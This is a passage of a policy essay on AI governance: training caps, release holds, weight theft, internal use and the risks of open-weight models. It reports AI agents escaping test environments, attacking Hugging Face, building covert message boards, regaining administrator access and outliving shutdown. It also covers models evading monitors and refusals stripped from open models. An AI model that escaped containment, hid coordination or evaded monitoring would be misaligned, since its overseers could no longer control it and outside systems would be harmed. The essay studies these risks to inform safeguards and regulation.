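A limit on training would have prevented all of these incidents if it had been low enough and imposed early enough. MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out models of this class. A higher cap might have made no difference at OpenAI. The company describes its research model as comparable in scale to Sol, so a cap that allowed Sol would probably have allowed the research model too, even though training in persistence and teamwork made the research model more dangerous.

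Rules on how developers train might therefore have worked better than a moderate limit on how much they train. In one test, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. This version carried out a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Faulty tasks are common. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it found problems in more than 10 percent of its training environments during a month-long review in the spring.

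Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) likewise traced the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it as it works.

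OpenAI's case is harder, because its agents had no direct internet access and got out through flaws nobody knew about. Several independent barriers would probably have stopped them, or at least given staff more time to react. But the better a model is at finding flaws, the less its developer can rely on having found them first. The repairs of early July lasted about a day. The British testers of Mythos 5 had deliberately given the model internet access, so they could not have isolated it better without changing the test.

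Monitoring also has weaknesses. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Newer models still misbehave, though less often. In a simulated hacking exercise designed to provoke harmful actions, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent.

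### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a withheld model's weights can use or publish the model, which defeats the release control. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them online. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model's weights would more likely keep its copy secret, and a regulator might still believe that nobody outside the company had access to the model.

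A model that nobody can buy is an especially attractive target for theft. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also warns that attacks could now come from AI models, including its own models trying to escape and other people's models trying to break in.

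OpenAI's own models have already attacked the company's systems. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They then took full control of a computing cluster and obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud services. Locking down the weights afterwards also took longer than expected. By July 23, staff had reported that every model in the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another saved version still running. This oversight suggests that a company may also fail to notice when someone steals a copy of its model.

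Holding a model back for longer gives thieves more time. If the chance of theft were 1 percent a month, the chance over a two-month hold would be about 2 percent, and over a year:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

General release doesn't end the risk of weight theft, because the developer still has to guard the weights, but it makes theft less valuable to someone who could buy access. Only a development control removes the risk altogether. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and included tighter controls on weight theft, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead over China, and a single theft could wipe out much of that lead.

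### Unreleased models in AI research

Apollo Research's 2025 report, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, notes that developers use their most advanced systems internally first and describes two main dangers of this practice. A misaligned model that helps with AI research could pass its faults on to its successors or weaken the methods meant to catch those faults, until people lose control. A company could also automate its research, pull far ahead of everyone else and gain enormous power before the public or the government noticed.

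The 2026 incidents provide some evidence for the first danger. The agents that set up the July message board had trained while an earlier board was open to them, and the habit they learned by accident persisted. After OpenAI closed the old route, they found a new way to build a board. No model designed this training on purpose, but if models write more of the training tasks and review more of the results, similar faults may spread with fewer people looking for them.

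The evidence for a growing gap is stronger. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. People at the companies told Mills that recent advances had made internal models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in tests. The public can see the proofs but can't try the models or measure what else they can do.

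Faster research makes the same delay before release more significant. Anthropic used Mythos-class models for about four months before the public could, and METR later estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed within a year. If that pace applied to the whole delay, the public would be behind by:

4 months × 2 = 8 months of progress at the earlier rate

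A permanent ban on release would let this gap grow for as long as internal research continued. The ban might slow that research by reducing the company's revenue, but the company could also move chips from serving customers to research. Regulators, rivals and people who defend computer systems would have to prepare for abilities they had never seen in use.

A gap between development and release gives the developer time to test a model and gives selected defenders time to repair software, as in Project Glasswing. But if the company spends that time mainly on building the next model rather than on safety work, holding back the current one gives the public little protection.

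### Release still adds users, targets and motives

The testing incidents don't show that release matters less than training. In each case, a model was trying to complete an exercise or cheat on it, and the known damage was limited. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious software belonged to security companies that were deliberately examining new packages. A criminal with a released model could choose to target a hospital and keep attacking until it paid.

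People with such motives already use released models. In September, Anthropic published a report on customers who had used Claude for weapons development, hacking, surveillance and fraud. According to CBS News, a group linked to Iran also tried to use Claude to recommend targets among US naval forces. Restricting Claude's release would have made such misuse much harder, but better isolation of Anthropic's own tests would not have affected it.

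Release also multiplies small risks. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI found that its commercial instructions and software can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack out-of-bounds systems in ExploitGym. If customers ran 100 million similar tasks at a hundredth of Anthropic's rate, the result would be:

100,000,000 × (6 ÷ 141,006) ÷ 100 ≈ 43 break-ins

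This is only an illustration, since it combines two companies' figures and ordinary customers rarely ask a model to hack anything. Even so, a product can cause more incidents than a test version with far weaker safeguards, because so many more people use the product.

Governments could also make internal use safer without capping training. American law already requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register, control access and report losses, even if they never sell anything. A similar rule for AI could let a company train a model of any size but require the company to record everything the model does, report any escape, and prove that the model is isolated before letting it use tools. Embedded evaluators could check that the company complies.

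Such a rule could also take some decisions away from staff who are under pressure to continue. If OpenAI had been obliged to stop all similar work after the first unauthorised internet access on May 26, it would have had six weeks to find the cause before agents got out again in July. The rule's main weakness is that it relies on containing a model that already exists. If Amodei is right to fear that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, even one failure might do unacceptable harm, which would strengthen the case for limiting training.

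### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Because the suit concerns conduct before release, it could make developers liable for dangerous testing even where no law limits training or requires a licence.

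OpenAI's own timeline may give the state useful evidence. It shows that staff saw unauthorised internet access in May and decided in June not to stop a suspicious run. OpenAI can respond that its agents used previously unknown flaws, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. A court will have to decide how much the company should have foreseen.

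The suit came four months after the attack. A court could make OpenAI pay or change its practices, and that prospect may make other developers more careful. But a lawsuit cannot undo the copying of private data, and it would be of little use after a catastrophe.

Lawsuits also depend on somebody discovering the harm and tracing it to a developer. Hugging Face noticed its attacker and reported the break-in to the police, but the victims Anthropic first reached knew nothing until the company told them. If disclosure mainly brings lawsuits, the next developer may search its records less thoroughly. Wijk and colleagues similarly feared that their own inquiry might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. A legal duty to report incidents, with heavier penalties for hiding them than for admitting them, would reduce that problem.

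## Experiments and measurements on open-weight models

No court or regulator can recall a model once its weights are public. The best downloadable models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so open releases limit how long withholding a closed model can keep its abilities scarce.

### Why nobody can undo a publication

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, fix safeguards, choose who uses the model or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). People can copy the weights, share them and run them on private machines where nobody else sees their prompts.

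CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported their accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI could do none of this to someone running its Kimi model at home. It could publish a corrected version, but a criminal would keep the old one. Honest users value the same permanence, because no supplier can change or withdraw the weights a company has downloaded and built on.

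Hardware limits the spread of open-weight models to some extent. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the software organisation Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points lower on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points lower. But a criminal can rent a server and look for a rental company that doesn't vet its customers.

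A published model can also become more dangerous after its release. The Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further post-training its earlier open model, GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward turning a known flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Anyone with enough chips and suitable training tasks could have started from the same public weights, and a limit on large pretraining runs would not have stopped them.

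An open-weight developer therefore has to take its precautions before it publishes the weights. Z.ai announced on August 14 that it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay, while customers could already use the hosted version. Two weeks is enough to find some faults in a model, but it gives the owners of vulnerable software very little time to fix it.

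### Tests of removed safeguards

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested models that had been altered to remove their refusals. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article, says that a reporter used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse.

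The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in all. Those figures are his own, but altered models are easy to find. CBS News counted more than 8,000 on Hugging Face under the usual search term. The newspaper's test is weaker evidence of how much harm the answers could do. Published reference works give the lethal doses of well-known poisons, so that particular answer would have helped a poisoner very little.

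Some open models need hardly any alteration before they will attempt potentially dangerous tasks. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks (ones with both medical and military uses) in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI also judged the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks.

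The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found more mixed results for GLM-5.2. The model blocked some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than American models did, and it seemed harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open models. That resistance protects companies that build products on GLM-5.2, but it does little against criminals, because anyone who runs the model themselves can get round its safeguards without relying on prompts.

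*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that Anthropic ran on GLM-5.3 after its release. Simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so it had an interest in this comparison. Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3 to refuse less, and the altered version still did most ordinary tasks as well as before, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

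### OpenAI's worst-case study

Removing a model's refusals exposes only the capabilities it already has, but a determined attacker could also train it to become more dangerous. OpenAI studied this possibility before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker with great skill and computing power might.

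For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then compared the trained versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other companies' open models.

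The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not advance the state of the art by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This is a better test for an open-weight release than counting refusals, because it measures what people could do with the weights. But it gives only a lower limit on the eventual danger, because attackers will have the same weights in 2028, along with better training methods and tools. OpenAI cannot take the weights back if a later test shows more danger.

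### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then checked the flagged documents with a small classifier. The filtering increased training computation by less than 1 percent.

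The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats than the unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

That was still a cheap attack. With the formula for training compute used earlier, it required:

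6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 could do this in about nine hours. A state or a well-funded group could go much further, although it would also need to find or write more relevant text. The filtered models could also use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so a terrorist could supply it by connecting a filtered model to a search engine. The result may also not hold for models a hundred times larger, which may be able to work out missing facts from ordinary biology.

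OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this might make a model "naive", so that it fails to recognise when somebody is using it for a malicious purpose. This matters most for a hosted model that has to recognise dangerous requests. It matters less for an open model, because its refusals will not last long.

Filtering is better suited to biology than to hacking. Much of the most dangerous biological knowledge is in a limited number of specialised documents, and most users never need it. An attacker who wants to restore this knowledge to a model also has to check the model's answers in a laboratory, which is slow, expensive and risky. Hacking mostly relies on the same knowledge that programmers use to write and repair software, so a filter strict enough to remove it would make the model bad at ordinary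 programming.

Models also learn hacking by practice. A computer can generate thousands of exercises and check automatically whether an attack worked. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them improved even more than the company had aimed for. Filtering pretraining text would not prevent such a gain.

Data filtering is a control on development meant to make the finished weights safer to publish. It limits what goes into training, but not the size of the training run. Developers have to decide on filtering months before they know how capable the model will be. If testing then reveals a dangerous ability that the filter missed, filtering again means repeating pretraining. To check the filtering, a regulator would need access to the data or trustworthy records of the run, since tests of the finished model cannot prove that nothing dangerous remains.

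### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Some researchers try to make safeguards part of the weights, so that fine-tuning does not remove them. In one common approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training. If *w* stands for the weights and *A*(*w*) for the weights after a simulated attack, training looks for the *w* that minimises:

loss on useful tasks(*w*) + *c* × harmfulness(*A*(*w*))

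The number *c* sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for protection. Tamirisa and colleagues used a method of this kind in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and their models withstood many of the fine-tuning attacks the researchers tried. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues then found that fairly small changes to an attack could defeat defences that had looked strong.

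Work in 2026 has concentrated on this weakness. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field, because each research group chooses its own attacks and measure of success. It offers a common test and applies it to 21 open models, some with special defences, under nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken safeguards by accident. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries to improve the defence by scaling up the attacks that the developer simulates.

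Even a good defence of this kind faces very long odds after publication. Suppose 1,000 people try to break it independently and each has a 1 percent chance:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

Once one person defeats a model's tamper resistance, they can post the altered copy for everyone else. Tamper resistance may still be worth having if it delays the first success by some months, but a regulator should not treat it as equivalent to keeping the weights private.

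### The open-weight lag

The longer open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the longer a closed model's abilities stay scarce. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for models published between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes mainly from an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it rests on only a few simulated networks. None of them had active defenders, so a model would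 get less far against a well-protected company.

The open models were cheaper too. One long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. The DeepSeek run did not get as far, however. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

Other measures give roughly similar gaps. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a combined index of hacking tests from Epoch AI. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index.

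| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Best open models up to September 1 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
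| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 64 days |
| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo, December | 175 days |

A model can be close to the frontier in general and well behind it in hacking. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's index when Moonshot published it, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found a much larger gap. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never achieved the most serious result, which is running the attacker's own code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best American models, with their safeguards off, did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

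On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying the attack, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody gives it initial access.

GLM-5.3 closed much of the remaining gap within weeks. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and at least six months after Anthropic began using models of that class internally. Most measures of the lag start from a closed model's public release, so they leave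 out the period of internal use before it.

The lag may also be shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, and that for closed models it doubles every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up after *t* months, where:

*t* ÷ 3.9 − *t* ÷ 5.5 = 4.4 ÷ 5.5, so *t* ≈ 11

This forecast is weak because Mozilla campaigns for open models, small errors in the doubling times would greatly change the answer, and a single release can move the lag by months. AISI says only that the future of the gap is uncertain.

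### What the lag does to a hold

Suppose open developers match a new ability six months after it first appears in a closed model, and the company that built the closed model withholds it for nine months. The ability then stays scarce for:

the smaller of 9 and 6 = 6 months

During the last three months, the company still loses sales and its customers still lack the product, but a ransomware gang can download something equally good. Six months is also a maximum, because a rival could sell a similar model sooner or a thief could publish the weights. In the two-developer game, if an outsider's model takes six months on average to appear, the chance of it appearing is about one in six each month, so the deal holds with a detection delay of two months instead of six.

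The completed holds of 2026 were probably too short for the lag to matter, but the lag would undermine proposals to withhold models for a year or never release them. It would also undermine a hold on development that binds only the leading closed developers, since open developers can keep training.

### Distillation

Withholding a closed model may lengthen the lag, because it makes distillation harder. The developer of a "student" model sends the closed "teacher" model a large number of questions, then trains the student to lower its perplexity on the answers. The method is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid to discover what good answers look like. A million answers of 5,000 tokens would cost $125,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. Training a student the size of GLM-5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, on all of them once would take:

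6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 34 days of computing on one H100, or roughly 1 percent of the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The student must already be a capable model, and a serious campaign might be many times larger. Even so, a limit on compute would do little to prevent it, whereas the teacher's developer can watch for suspicious accounts or choose not to release the model.

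Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the recent progress comes from distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond, and this remains unproven. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but cannot make them equal or better.

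Kimi K3's results fit the idea that distillation copies some skills better than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so badly at writing exploits. One possible reason is that the American models on sale filter out requests for exploits, so anyone copying their answers would get few good examples. If so, a closed model's safeguards also make its most dangerous skills harder to copy.

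GLM-5.3 is harder to interpret because Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos Preview, was on sale for part of the two months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Z.ai attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. If distillation normally saved an open developer two months, withholding the closed model would lengthen a six-month lag to eight, and the nine-month hold would be useful for eight months instead of six. If the open developer could do without distillation, the hold would still be useful for only six months.

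### Total risk and added risk

A model's total risk is the harm that people could do with it. Its added risk is the increase over what they could already do with other models and tools:

added risk = harm expected with the new model − harm expected without it

A dangerous model can add little risk if an equal one is already available. A company that has withheld a hacking model therefore has less reason to keep withholding it once somebody publishes a comparable one. The added risk depends on which models attackers can already use. Claude Mythos 5 is better at hacking than GLM-5.3, but only selected organisations have access to it, so its existence does not make GLM-5.3 harmless. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, which is a claim about added risk.

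OpenAI's study of gpt-oss assessed total risk by comparing the model with the High threshold, and added risk by comparing it with other open models. A developer that relied only on added risk could justify almost any release once a model nearly as dangerous was openly available. Suppose attackers using existing open models can break into 10 of every 100 companies, and three developers release new models one after another that raise the number to 14, 18 and 22. Each model adds four, so each would pass a rule that allowed an increase of up to five. Together they more than double the number of companies at risk, and none can be withdrawn.

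A rule on publication therefore also needs a limit on total risk. Without one, each release raises the baseline for judging the next. OpenAI's clause on rivals has a similar problem, because one careless company can lower everyone's standards.

### The dispute over openness

The publication of Kimi K3 set off a public argument about open weights in July 2026. American officials were considering action against Chinese open models, including sanctions on laboratories they accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24, dozens of companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking the US government not to restrict open weights. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it, and by August 3 it had more than 270 signatories.

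The signatories argue partly on economic grounds that start-ups and universities can build on a free model without training one, that customers can keep their data on their own machines, and that competition lowers prices. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also say that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that the developer of a closed model might miss or hide.

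Hugging Face's experience after the July break-in supports the point about defenders. Its investigators wanted to use AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but safeguards on leading closed models blocked their requests because the requests contained real attack code. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack, though it says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

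Developers of closed models could solve part of this problem by approving trusted investigators in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer more permissive access to security professionals who register. But a small company may not think of registering until somebody has attacked it, and even then it may not want to send its passwords to an outside provider.

Attackers can use the same models. In October, researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It did so for six recent versions of Firefox with about $1,000 worth of computing. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer if the victim simply loaded a web page. Mozilla had already found and repaired these flaws, but it still had to get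 the repairs to users in time. More access to capable models would help with that only if it sped up testing and distribution.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter's economic case and writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

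He disagrees with the signatories that wide access favours defenders, and thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon fairly quickly with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. This objection is strong because a biological defence cannot be copied to everyone overnight like a software update. It also fits the evidence on filtering, since biology is both the area where open access seems most dangerous and the one where developers can remove dangerous knowledge with the least harm to other users.

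Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to cover foreign developers to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since it would suffer from them too. China's draft export rules also suggest it is willing to restrict some open releases for its own reasons. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would rather have the United States compete by developing safer open models. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to companies whose models met set performance and safety standards, and closed laboratories could sell these companies the right to distil closed models. This might draw honest users away from riskier models, but criminals could keep using the copies they already had. The plan also depends on tamper-resistance methods that do not yet work reliably.

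Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, makes a case for waiting to campaign for a ban on open models. Its author expects some criminals to cause serious damage with these models, and governments to act quickly afterward. Campaigning before then would use up political support and probably fail. If closed models stay about six months ahead, their developers would also have that long to warn everyone of coming dangers. The author admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the first one using an open model might already be a disaster.

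This argument is more convincing for chips or hosted models, which governments can restrict after a warning. A ban on open weights after the first serious attack would stop later releases, but everyone who had already downloaded the model used in the attack, including the attackers, would still have it.
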